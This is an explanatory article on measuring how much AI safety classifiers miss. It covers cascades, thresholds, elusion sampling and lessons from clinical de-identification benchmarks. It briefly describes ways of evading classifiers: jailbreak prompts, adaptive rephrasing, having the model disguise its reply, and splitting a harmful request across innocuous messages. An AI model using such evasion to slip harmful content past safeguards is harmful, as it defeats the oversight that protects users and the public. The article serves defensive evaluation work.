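# Measuring the recall of safety classifiers on language model inputs and outputs

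## What safety classifiers do and what recall measures

A safety classifier is a model that labels a language model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Safety classifiers are also called filters or guard models. The operator of the language model uses the label to block the text, cut off a reply partway, or queue the conversation for human review. Some classifiers cover one subject, such as chemical weapons, and others apply a broad policy that ranges from fraud to self-harm.

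Recall is the share of truly harmful items that a classifier flags. A classifier with a recall of 95% catches 95 of every 100 harmful items and lets five through, so its miss rate is 5%. A classifier's performance can affect when a developer releases a model. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Holding a classifier to a standard requires measuring how much it misses, which is harder than it sounds.

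### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier labels the user's prompt before the language model answers, and an output classifier labels the reply. Chat products display replies as the model writes them, so a label that arrived only at the end would come after the user had seen the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic output classifier that gives a score at every token (a word or piece of a word). Each score estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once a score passes a set limit.

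An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. Some replies look harmless alone but harmful beside the request they answer, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which cost about 50% more to run. Systems that browse the web or operate software can be filtered at more points. OpenAI's 2025 safety report *ChatGPT agent* describes a filter that scans user messages, calls to outside tools and the final output.

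Some filters are used to review conversations after the fact rather than in real time. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier from the company Reflection for teams that review logged conversations. It scores the request and the response separately, in 14 harm categories each, and by default flags either one when any of its 14 scores reaches 0.5.

Checking every message with a model as capable as the one it guards can double the cost of a service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). The usual solution is a cascade, in which a cheap model screens all the traffic and passes only the suspicious items to a more expensive one. The cheap model is often a probe, a small classifier that adds almost no cost because its input is the internal activity that the guarded model already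 computes while processing the text.

Kramár and colleagues define their cascade with two limits on the probe's score. The system passes items at or below the lower limit, flags items at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model for classification. This let them call the language model on fewer than 10% of items and still miss fewer harmful ones than the language model did alone. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade on a month of live traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

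In a cascade where the first stage can only pass an item or escalate it, the second stage never receives the items that the first passes. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful items and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Developers therefore set a low threshold for escalation in the first stage. OpenAI required its first tier to reach a recall of at least 0.95 and accepted lower precision to achieve it. That tier only separates biology from other subjects, so its 0.95 is a recall for biology in general. The second tier, a reasoning model with its own recall, judges whether a biological text is dangerous.

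Classifiers are separate from the refusals that developers train into the language model itself. OpenAI tested the two layers separately. On hard prompts written by testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model without filters avoided an unsafe answer 87.9% of the time, leaving the filters to handle the rest. Readers who confuse the layers can misread published numbers. Sharma and colleagues report that a model guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts built to get round safeguards), against 14% for the same model without them. The 95% is the combined refusal rate of the model and classifiers. If we take both figures at face value, the classifiers flagged at least 81% of the attempts, since the model alone would have refused no more than 14%. Their recall on that set could be higher, depending on how many of the attempts they flagged the model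 would also have refused.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An item is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
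|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 caught (true positives, TP) | 4,995 wrongly flagged (false positives, FP) | 5,945 |
| Not flagged | 50 missed (false negatives, FN) | 994,005 rightly passed (true negatives, TN) | 994,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the common measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
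| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 950 / 5,945 = 16% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 4,995 / 999,000 = 0.5% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all items | 5,945 / 1,000,000 = 0.59% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all items | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Elusion rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 50 / 994,055 = 0.005% |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, comes out at only 16%. The classifier errs on just one harmless conversation in 200, but there are so many harmless conversations that the false alarms outnumber the catches by five to one. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for prevalence,

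precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

On a test set in which half the items were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.5%. Test sets tend to have a similar share of harmful items. In the one that Ovalle and colleagues built, 1,479 of the 3,195 requests (46%) are harmful, so precision measured there is a poor guide to precision on a live service. The formula for recall does not include *p*, so recall would be the same on a live service if the harmful items in the test were like those in real traffic.

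The elusion rate comes from document review for lawsuits. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines it as above and describes it as the precision of the unreviewed documents. People confuse it with the miss rate because both count the same 50 missed conversations. The miss rate divides them by the 1,000 harmful conversations, and the elusion rate divides them by the 994,055 unflagged ones. A classifier with much lower recall can have the same elusion rate of 0.005%. If only 100 of the million conversations were harmful and the classifier missed 50 of them, the elusion rate would still be 0.005%, but recall would be 50%.

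Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, is an even worse guide to misses. In the example, accuracy is 99.5%. A filter that flagged nothing would score 99.9%, because it would be wrong about only the 1,000 harmful conversations in a million. If the original classifier's recall fell from 95% to 50%, its accuracy would fall only from 99.50% to 99.45%.

The flag rate is the easiest of these numbers to obtain because counting flags takes no human judgment. It is informative about recall only when combined with prevalence. A filter cannot catch more harmful items than it flags, so recall can be no higher than the flag rate divided by the prevalence. With a flag rate of 0.05%, like that of Anthropic's cascade, a filter would flag 500 of the million conversations and could catch at most half of the 1,000 harmful ones. Anthropic's system looks only for material on chemical,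 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is presumably much rarer than one conversation in a thousand. This ceiling may therefore not limit its recall, but confirming that would require knowing the prevalence.

### The threshold

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold, which Kramár and colleagues write as τ. Lowering τ catches more harmful items but also raises more false alarms. A recall figure therefore applies to a classifier at one threshold, and means little without the false positive rate at that threshold.

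When Ovalle and colleagues' classifier was allowed to flag at most 5% of safe requests, it caught 1,162 of the 1,479 harmful ones (78.6%). With the limit at 10%, it caught 1,310 (88.6%). On their test set, raising the limit added 148 catches and about 86 false alarms. On the invented service, where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the same change would add 100 catches and some 50,000 false alarms (500 for each extra catch), too many for a team with a handful of reviewers to check.

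Some models lose much more recall than others as the limit tightens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that Ovalle and colleagues prompted to act as a classifier, caught 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit, almost the same as their own model. At the 5% limit it caught 46.6%. They attribute the drop to reasoning models' scores clustering near 0 and 1. When many safe and harmful items have nearly the same high score, a threshold high enough to let the safe ones through also lets through many of the harmful ones.

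Developers choose their thresholds by different rules, few of which fix recall directly. Ovalle and colleagues cap the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their experimental classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Each of these rules limits or penalises false alarms, and recall follows from the resulting threshold. OpenAI's rule for its first tier does start from recall, but the guarantee holds only for the test data the company used to pick the threshold, where the labels marking which texts concerned biology were synthetic.

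### Why recall is harder to know than precision

An operator can estimate precision by reviewing the conversations the classifier flagged, which in the example means reading all 5,945 or a random few hundred of them. Recall is harder to estimate because the operator also needs to know about the 50 harmful conversations the classifier missed, which are unlabeled among the 994,055 it passed. Users may complain when a filter wrongly blocks them, but someone who gets harmful text past it has no reason to report it.

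People who search large document collections have long faced this problem. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that recall depends on the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, including those the search missed. When there are too many unretrieved documents to read, reviewers can check a random sample of them. A small sample may contain no relevant documents, which makes recall look perfect. The paper adds that people who evaluate their own search systems this way have a perverse incentive to use smaller samples, which are less likely to include a relevant document the search missed.

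Such a check can be weak. In the invented service, a reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations has about a 5% chance of finding even one of the 50 misses. If the classifier missed twice as many, the chance would still be only about 10%.

Clinical de-identification is an older field with the same difficulty. Before hospitals share patients' notes for research, they run software to remove names, dates and other identifiers. A name that the software misses stays in the released text, and nobody will notice it without reading the note. But most notes contain several identifiers, so annotators can count the misses directly by reading a modest number of notes from start to finish. This approach is impractical for safety classifiers when one conversation in a thousand is harmful.

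Rarity is the first of four obstacles to measuring a safety classifier's recall. The second is that people and models disagree about which items are harmful. A recall estimate is only as good as the reference standard, the set of labels that the evaluator treats as the truth. A jury of language models labelled the training data for Iris Content Guard. When Ovalle and colleagues compared the jury's labels with the majority view of three human annotators, the two agreed on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The disagreement rates, 12% and 17%, are larger than many of the miss rates that developers would like to measure.

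The third obstacle is distribution shift, where the text a classifier receives in use differs from the text its developers tested it on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and had to design new kinds of probe to handle them. The fourth is adversarial rephrasing, in which users rewrite a request, or have the model disguise its reply, until the harmful content gets past the classifier. Kramár and colleagues' improved probes did not significantly lower the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the researchers cite work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible.

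## Clinical note benchmarks and what counts as one miss

Early reports on de-identification software gave high recall figures that were hard to compare. Sweeney's 1996 Scrub system found 99–100% of the identifiers in its author's test set, but neither the details of that test set nor the false positive rate is available, according to *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008). Other researchers tested their software only on patients' names, or only on pathology reports. Later, researchers could test different systems on the same shared collections of labelled notes. Even then, recall depends on whether the scorer counts missed words, missed identifiers, notes with a leak, or patients with a leak. A system that misses 1% of identifiers can still leak something about most patients.

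### The identifiers

The usual starting point is a US law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy guidelines, in effect since April 2003, give hospitals two ways to treat records as de-identified. Either an expert documents that the risk of identifying a patient is "very small", or the hospital removes 18 types of identifier. Neamatullah and colleagues list the types as follows:

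- names, full or partial, but not initials
- places smaller than a state, including streets, cities and zip codes
- dates that relate to a person, except the year
- ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses (three types)
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers (five types)
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers (two types)
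- web addresses and internet protocol addresses (two types)
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints
- any other unique number, code or characteristic

Read literally, the removal route requires 100% recall, because a record with even one name left in it still contains a listed type of identifier.

Researchers adapt HIPAA's list of identifier types to their notes. Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits (2007), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification*, found only six of the types in their hospital records and added doctors' names and hospitals' names. Neamatullah and colleagues added clinicians' names, initials and years, which make up about 36% of the identifiers in their collection. Recall figures from two papers that cite HIPAA may therefore cover different types of identifiers.

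### Building the benchmarks

Neamatullah and colleagues built their benchmark from notes that intensive-care nurses typed at the end of each shift. It holds 2,434 notes on 163 patients, about 334,000 words, and researchers can obtain it through PhysioNet, a website that distributes medical data. Three clinicians independently labelled the identifiers in every note. A highly sensitive program then searched for any they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled the disagreements. These steps were necessary because a single clinician found only 81% of the identifiers on average. The fourth clinician also replaced each real identifier with an invented one of the same kind so that the team could share the notes.

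The finished collection has 1,779 identifiers. The team wrote 211 of them into the notes by hand, along with phrases like "Parkinson's tremor", where the surname is part of a medical term and should not be removed.

The two other standard benchmarks come from i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a US research project that ran shared tasks, in which every team gets the same labelled training data and every system is scored on the same test data. For the 2006 task, Uzuner and colleagues used 889 discharge summaries from Partners Healthcare, 669 for training and 220 for testing. A program labelled the summaries first. Three annotators then in turn reviewed each record and discussed any labels they disagreed on.

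The organisers deliberately made the 2006 test hard. They made fake names by shuffling the syllables of real ones, such as "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital", so that software could not simply look names up in a dictionary. The share of hospital names that included a word missing from the dictionaries rose from 65% in the original records to 91% in the benchmark. The organisers also gave some patients and doctors the names of diseases, treatments and tests. Recall on this benchmark therefore does not estimate recall on the original records.

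The 2014 task used 1,304 records (790 for training and 514 for testing) from 296 patients, so most patients appear several times. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods* counts 28,867 identifiers in these records, in 23 finer categories that include professions and usernames. Stubbs and Uzuner (2015) report that software replaced the identifiers with realistic substitutes and that people then read and corrected the records. Organisers ran a third English-language task in 2016, but its records are no longer distributed because of privacy concerns, according to *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*.

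### Scoring rules and results

Uzuner and colleagues scored the 2006 systems in two ways. Token-level scoring checks each word separately, so a system that removes "Mary" but leaves "Joe" gets half the credit for "Mary Joe". Instance-level scoring treats the whole name as one item and gives credit only if the system marks exactly the right words and puts them in the right category. A date labelled as an ID number counts as an error, even though the software would have removed it from the text.

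Recall can depend heavily on what counts as a miss. The 2006 test set has 119 locations. The system that did best on them got 69 exactly right, labelled 5 as hospitals, marked 7 partially and missed 38 completely. Its recall for locations is 58% if only exact matches count, 62% if the five with the wrong label also count, and 68% if the partial matches count too. The words left out of the partial matches tended to be state abbreviations such as "MA", which HIPAA allows in a de-identified record, so 68% is probably the fairest figure for judging the system as a privacy tool.

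Another problem is deciding where one identifier ends. *The Challenges of Creating a Gold Standard*, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives the example "The 5th, 6th and 18th of June 1965". The phrase seems to contain three full dates, but also the word "and", which belongs to none of them. A system that misses the phrase has made one, three or more errors, depending on the annotators' convention.

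Most of these studies report an F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best 2006 systems scored above 98% at token level, with all categories combined. All the systems scored lower at instance level, and at both levels they differed more in recall than in precision. Because the F-measure weights precision and recall equally, it can give a low score to a system that a privacy officer would prefer. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* describes a later system with 98% recall, 62% precision and an F-measure of 76% on the same 220 test records. It would have ranked first in recall and last in precision among the original seven teams.

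For 2014, Stubbs and Uzuner give a mean F-measure of 0.872 across the systems and a maximum of 0.964. But Yang and Garibaldi, who developed the winning system, report a score of 93.6% for it in *Automatic detection of protected health information from clinic narratives*. The two top scores probably differ because the matching rules or the sets of categories differed. Later studies on these benchmarks vary in similar ways. Some score only whether each word is correctly marked as an identifier or not, while others also require the right HIPAA category. Chomutare warns in *Clinical Notes De-Identification* that apparent improvements cannot be taken at face value for this reason.

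Neamatullah and colleagues' software missed 59 of the 1,779 identifiers in the nursing notes, a recall of 0.967. They had tuned it on the same notes, so they also tested it on 1,836 new notes. Their main aim in that test was to find what the software missed, so they did not label every identifier. Fourteen reviewers read the notes after an early version of the software had processed them and looked only for identifiers that remained, with a cash incentive for whoever found the most.

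Counting the identifiers left in the notes gives the number of misses, but calculating recall also requires the total number of identifiers. The team estimated that total from the first collection, which had 474 identifiers per 100,000 words. With 27 misses per 100,000 words, recall is 1 − 27/474, or 0.943. This estimate assumes that both sets of notes were equally dense in identifiers and that the reviewers found every identifier.

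Recent systems score in the same range. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) tested three open models, each small enough to run on a personal computer, on triage notes from the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital. Prompting alone gave no useful results, so they trained the models further on 6,097 notes, half of which they had selected for variety. Each model rewrote each note with placeholders in place of identifiers, or returned "ANONYMOUS" if it detected none. Two experts labelled the 3,000 test notes independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The best model, Mistral 7B, had a recall of 96.3% per identifier and a precision of 97.2%.

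Berzi, Berényi and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records*, trained smaller models that label names and numbers in the text. They ran one of their best models on documents containing 12,472 identifiers, then searched the output for identifiers it had missed. The first pass left 147, or 1.2%. A second pass over the output reduced this to 41, or 0.3%, most of which were fragments, such as a forename without its surname. The 99.67% removal rate in the abstract was measured after both passes.

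Some developers still use rules rather than trained models. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* (Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that de-identifies reports of suspected child abuse in South Australia. The software takes the names and addresses in a report's structured fields and searches the free text for variants of them. It replaces each person's name with a role, such as "father", so that researchers can still tell who did what. In a test on 100 reports, recall ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 depending on the type of identifier.

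### From identifiers to notes and patients

These figures, except the F-measures, are shares of words or identifiers. A hospital that wants to release notes also needs to know how many notes still contain an identifier and how many patients have at least one such note.

Let *r* be the recall per identifier and *n* the number of identifiers in a note. If misses are independent, meaning that one miss makes another no more or less likely, the chance that the software catches everything in the note is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is

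1 − *r*ⁿ.

If recall is 99% and a note has 20 identifiers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For a patient who has 200 identifiers in ten such notes, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Recall per identifier | Notes with a leak (20 identifiers) | Patients with a leak (ten notes) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 18% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 2% |

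To keep leaks to 1% of these patients, the software could miss only about one identifier in 20,000.

The example of 20 identifiers a note is realistic for discharge summaries but not for every kind of text. The collections described above differ widely:

| Texts | Number of texts | Identifiers | Average per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes, before additions by hand | 2,434 | 1,568 | 0.64 |
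| Emergency triage notes (test set) | 3,000 | 1,919 | 0.64 |
| i2b2 2006 discharge summaries | 889 | 19,498 | 22 |
| i2b2 2014 records | 1,304 | 28,867 | 22 |
| Child protection reports (test set) | 100 | about 12,900 | 129 |

If recall were 99% and misses were independent, well under 1% of the nursing notes would contain a leak, compared with about 20% of the i2b2 records. A child protection report with 129 identifiers would have a 73% chance of containing one. A reader therefore can't work out how likely a document is to contain a leak from recall alone.

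The share of notes with a leak also depends on which notes are in the denominator. Only 935 of the 3,000 triage notes contained identifiers, and Mistral 7B left an identifier in 63 of them. That is 6.7% of the notes that had identifiers, which describes the software, but only 2.1% of all the notes, which describes what a recipient would get. Similarly, a safety classifier's miss rate describes the classifier, while its elusion rate describes the traffic it passes.

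Even a single paper can mix denominators. Dorémus and colleagues found four notes that still contained a name, and they give recall for names as 0.9915 in one place and 99.8% in another. Four failures out of about 470 would give the first figure and four out of about 2,000 the second, a fourfold difference in miss rate.

### When misses cluster

The assumption that misses are independent is rarely exactly true. Suppose 1,000 notes each contain 20 identifiers and the software misses 1% of the identifiers, or 200 in total. If every miss falls in a different note, 200 notes have a leak. If the misses fall four to a note, only 50 notes do. In the extreme case, the software misses every identifier in ten notes and none in the rest, so 1% of notes have a leak.

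When every note has *n* identifiers and the miss rate is *m*, the share of notes with a leak lies between *m* and *n* × *m*. The exact share is *n* × *m* divided by the average number of misses in a leaking note. If misses are rare and independent, the share is near the top of the range (18% in the example, where the maximum is 20%). Clustering therefore mostly lowers the number of notes affected, but those notes leak more identifiers. The same reasoning applies to patients. If each patient has ten notes with 200 identifiers in total, the average is two misses per patient, so the share of patients with a leak could be anywhere between 1% and 100%.

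Scoring the same output by identifier and by note lets readers check whether the misses cluster in a few notes. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained to remove names from British reports of suspected side effects. The test set had 5,042 reports, of which 71 contained a name. Those names came to 179 words, counting initials as words, and the model caught 155 (87%). The 24 it missed were spread over 13 reports, so 18% of the reports with names leaked at least part of one.

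These reports contained an average of 2.5 name words each. If misses occurred independently at that rate, about 30% of the reports would contain a leak, which is 21 or 22 reports rather than 13. The table gives the same comparison for the three models that Dorémus and colleagues tested on notes with an average of 2.05 identifiers each.

| System | Recall per item | Clean notes expected if misses are independent | Clean notes observed |
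|---|---|---|---|
| Name removal, side-effect reports | 87% | 70% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, triage notes | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B, triage notes | 80% | 64% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8×7B, triage notes | 77% | 58% | 64% |

All four systems left more notes with no missed identifiers than independence predicts. Part of this gap comes from the prediction itself rather than from clustering, because the prediction treats every note as having the average number of identifiers. If some notes have many and most have one or two, fewer notes will leak even when the misses are independent. This could explain the whole gap for Mistral 7B, which missed about 72 identifiers in 63 notes, barely more than one per note. By comparison, the side-effect reports with a leak averaged almost two missed words each.

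Some of the clustering comes from how the systems work. A full name has at least two words, and a model that fails to recognise an unfamiliar name may leave all of them in, as happened in one of the 13 side-effect reports. Other failures affect the whole text. For 29 of the 63 triage notes that Mistral 7B failed to clean, it removed nothing because it returned "ANONYMOUS", the output it was supposed to give for notes without identifiers.

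Repetition has a similar effect. The software that Neamatullah and colleagues wrote keeps a list of the names it has found in a patient's notes and removes them wherever they reappear. If a visiting son's name appears beside the word "son" even once, the software removes it everywhere in those notes. If no mention has such a cue and the name is not in a dictionary, the software can miss every mention.

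Lukmanjaya and colleagues found that repeated nicknames added to the misses in the child protection reports. Nicknames do not appear in the structured fields, so the software had nothing to match them with, and each mention counted as a separate miss. If misses were independent, 129 identifiers per report and a recall of about 95% would mean a leak in practically every report. The paper's error analysis shows only that at least 32 of the 100 reports leaked a name, because it counts reports separately for each type of error and a report can have several. A count of distinct people whose names remained in the reports would be more useful than a count of mentions, because a reader who sees a nickname 20 times has still learned only one nickname.

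### Pooled and per-category recall

Pooled recall divides the number of identifiers caught by the total number of identifiers, so common categories dominate it. Macro-averaged recall is the plain average of the recall for each category. Lukmanjaya and colleagues report a macro-averaged recall of 0.88, and their figures for each category imply a pooled recall of about 0.95.

| Identifier | Mentions | Recall | Approximate misses |
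|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 7,464 | 0.92 | 600 |
| Dates | 2,684 | 1.00 | fewer than 15 |
| Addresses | 1,001 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Reference numbers | 572 | 0.96 | 23 |
| Times | 541 | 0.94 | 32 |
| Phone numbers | 466 | 1.00 | fewer than 3 |
| Schools | 113 | 0.92 | 9 |
| Hospitals | 52 | 0.62 | 20 |
| Early learning centres | 17 | 0.61 | 7 |

Hospitals and early learning centres pull the macro average down, though they make up only 0.5% of the mentions and about 4% of the misses. About 85% of the misses are names, which the researchers place in the highest-risk category. Pooled recall is high mainly because the software handles dates and addresses almost perfectly. For someone worried about names, the relevant figure is the recall for names, 0.92, rather than either average.

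Other systems can also score high overall and very low on one category. Berzi and colleagues measured an overall F-measure of at least 0.977 for every model on their validation documents, but the lowest score for a single category was 0.73. In the 2006 shared task, locations were about 2% of the identifiers in the test set, so the 38 locations that the best system missed completely would lower its pooled recall by less than one percentage point.

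Pooled recall also depends on the mix of identifiers in the notes, so it can change even if recall for each category stays the same. When Neamatullah and colleagues removed the lists of local towns, hospitals, patients and staff from their software, recall for locations fell from 0.97 to 0.37, while recall for patients', relatives' and clinicians' names stayed above 0.97. Overall recall fell from 0.967 to 0.834. Locations were about a fifth of the identifiers in those notes. If they had been 2%, as in the 2006 test set, the same failure would have lowered overall recall by little more than a percentage point.

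Reporting recall separately for the serious categories is one way to account for severity. Neamatullah and colleagues did this for the types of information that HIPAA lists and found a recall of 0.961, close to the overall figure. This division is still coarse, because it groups a patient's name with the date of a blood test. Recall also does not measure whether a leaked item would identify anyone.

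### The unit for a safety classifier

The operator of a safety classifier can similarly count harmful messages, conversations, users, or coordinated campaigns by several accounts. Developers usually test classifiers on single messages or exchanges, but the harm they want to prevent may involve many. If a user spreads one harmful request over several messages that each look innocuous, no single message is a fair test, and only the conversation can be labelled harmful.

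De-identification has one goal, to leave nothing behind. A safety classifier can have two, and they call for opposite calculations. If the aim is to block harmful answers, one miss may be enough for the user to succeed, as one leaked name spoils a note. If the aim is to find users who deserve an investigation, one catch may be enough. Suppose 100 users each send ten harmful messages and the classifier catches 90% of the messages:

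| | Misses independent | Each user's messages all caught or all missed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90% | 90% |
| Users with at least one message flagged | almost 100% | 90% |
| Users who get nothing past the classifier | 35% | 90% |

If misses are independent, the classifier flags nearly every user at least once, but 65 of the 100 users get at least one harmful message past it. If misses are completely clustered, ten users get every harmful message through and the operator never learns of them. The second row would matter most to a team that reviews logged conversations, as the users of Iris Content Guard do, and the third to the operator of a real-time filter for weapons questions.

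Real traffic presumably lies between the two columns. A user's messages tend to share a language, a subject and a style, so a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the next. A user who finds a wording that gets past the classifier also has a reason to keep using it. Recall per message doesn't measure how strong this effect is, so an operator has to group its test items by user and count again.

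The same calculation applies to campaigns, which involve more messages. If the misses were independent, even a classifier that catches only 5% of messages would almost certainly flag at least one of 200. But if the accounts all fill in one template, the classifier may pass the template every time, and the 200 messages are then closer to a single trial. A flag on one account exposes the others only if the operator can connect them.

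Repetition also distorts recall on test sets. If 1,000 harmful test prompts are variations on 50 basic requests, a classifier can lose many points of recall by failing on one request that has many variations. The nickname in the child protection reports had the same effect. Reporting recall per request alongside recall per prompt would show whether the misses come from many requests or a few.

A reply that an output classifier stops partway is similar to a partial match. A scorer who counts any stopped reply as caught will report a higher recall than one who checks whether the dangerous part had already appeared. A classifier with several categories, like Iris Content Guard, may also flag a message under the wrong one. A fraudulent request flagged as harassment would count as a catch if the operator blocks everything flagged, but perhaps as a miss if the operator sends each category to a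 different team.

The difference between pooled and per-category recall matters more for safety classifiers than for patients' notes, because the harms vary so much in severity. The invented test set below has 1,000 harmful messages. The last column gives severity weights, under which one weapons message counts as much as 100 insults.

| Category | Messages | Caught | Recall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
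| Insults | 900 | 873 | 97% | 1 |
| Self-harm | 80 | 76 | 95% | 10 |
| Weapons | 20 | 10 | 50% | 100 |

Pooled recall is 959/1,000, or 96%, and the macro average is 81%. To weight recall by severity, multiply the catches and the totals in each category by the weight before dividing:

weighted recall = (873 × 1 + 76 × 10 + 10 × 100) / (900 × 1 + 80 × 10 + 20 × 100) = 2,633 / 3,700 = 71%.

People will disagree about the weights, which are a judgment, but readers can apply their own if a developer publishes the number of messages and catches for each category. Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few items. Missing two more weapons messages would lower pooled recall by 0.2 percentage points but weighted recall by more than five.

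## Estimating misses by sampling the text that was not flagged

The calculations so far require the number of misses, which is known for a fully labelled test set. On live traffic, operators must estimate it by reading a sample of the text the filter passed. How much they need to read depends mainly on how rare misses are and on the sampling method.

### Verification bias

If reviewers read only flagged conversations, every harmful conversation they find is one the filter caught, so the calculated recall is 100% for any filter that catches anything. Staff may also find a few misses in other ways, such as while investigating a banned user. The calculated recall might then drop to 95%, but that figure would mostly reflect how hard anyone looked for misses.

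Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented screening programme of 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

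In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to all patients with the same scan result. If 50 of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans probably did. If 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans did. The corrected recall is 67/(67 + 50), or 57%.

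The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients with worrying symptoms, cancer would be more common among the 40 than among the other 360, and the correction would overstate the misses. An operator can satisfy the assumption by choosing unflagged conversations at random instead of using ones found through complaints. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests used together, which is similar to a service where several detectors determine what reviewers see.

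Flagged and unflagged conversations also need to be checked with the same definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that recall comes out too high if doctors use a better test on patients with positive results than on the rest. An operator would make the same mistake if experts checked the flagged conversations and a cheap language model checked the others.

When the sample contains few misses, one more or one fewer can greatly change even a validly corrected recall. If the 40 biopsies in the invented programme had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a human papillomavirus test. Only 122 of the study's 435 participants had the definitive examination, and one missed case among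 them would have lowered the recall to 70%.

### Elusion sampling and the rule of three

Applied to a filter, the correction has four steps:

1. Count the harmful conversations among the flagged ones.
2. Draw a random sample of unflagged conversations and label them.
3. Divide the number of harmful conversations in the sample by the sample size, which estimates the elusion rate.
4. Multiply that rate by the number of unflagged conversations to estimate the misses, then divide the catches by the catches plus the misses.

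Suppose a filter flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and reviewers who read all 5,000 find 800 harmful. They then read 3,000 of the 995,000 unflagged conversations and find none harmful. The estimated elusion rate is zero and the estimated recall is 100%, but the filter could still have missed hundreds of harmful conversations.

If the true elusion rate is *e*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations are all harmless is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *e* gives the exact upper bound at 95% confidence:

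*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean reviews the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which allows about 995 misses among the 995,000 unflagged conversations (993 by the exact formula). The reviewers have therefore shown only that recall exceeds 800/(800 + 995), or about 45%.

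Showing a higher recall takes many more reviews, all of them clean:

| Recall to show | Most misses allowed | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 3,700 |
| 80% | 200 | 15,000 |
| 90% | 89 | 34,000 |
| 95% | 42 | 71,000 |

The rule of three assumes that the same unflagged conversation can be drawn more than once. Reviewers would not read a conversation twice, and correcting for this lowers the last figure to about 67,000.

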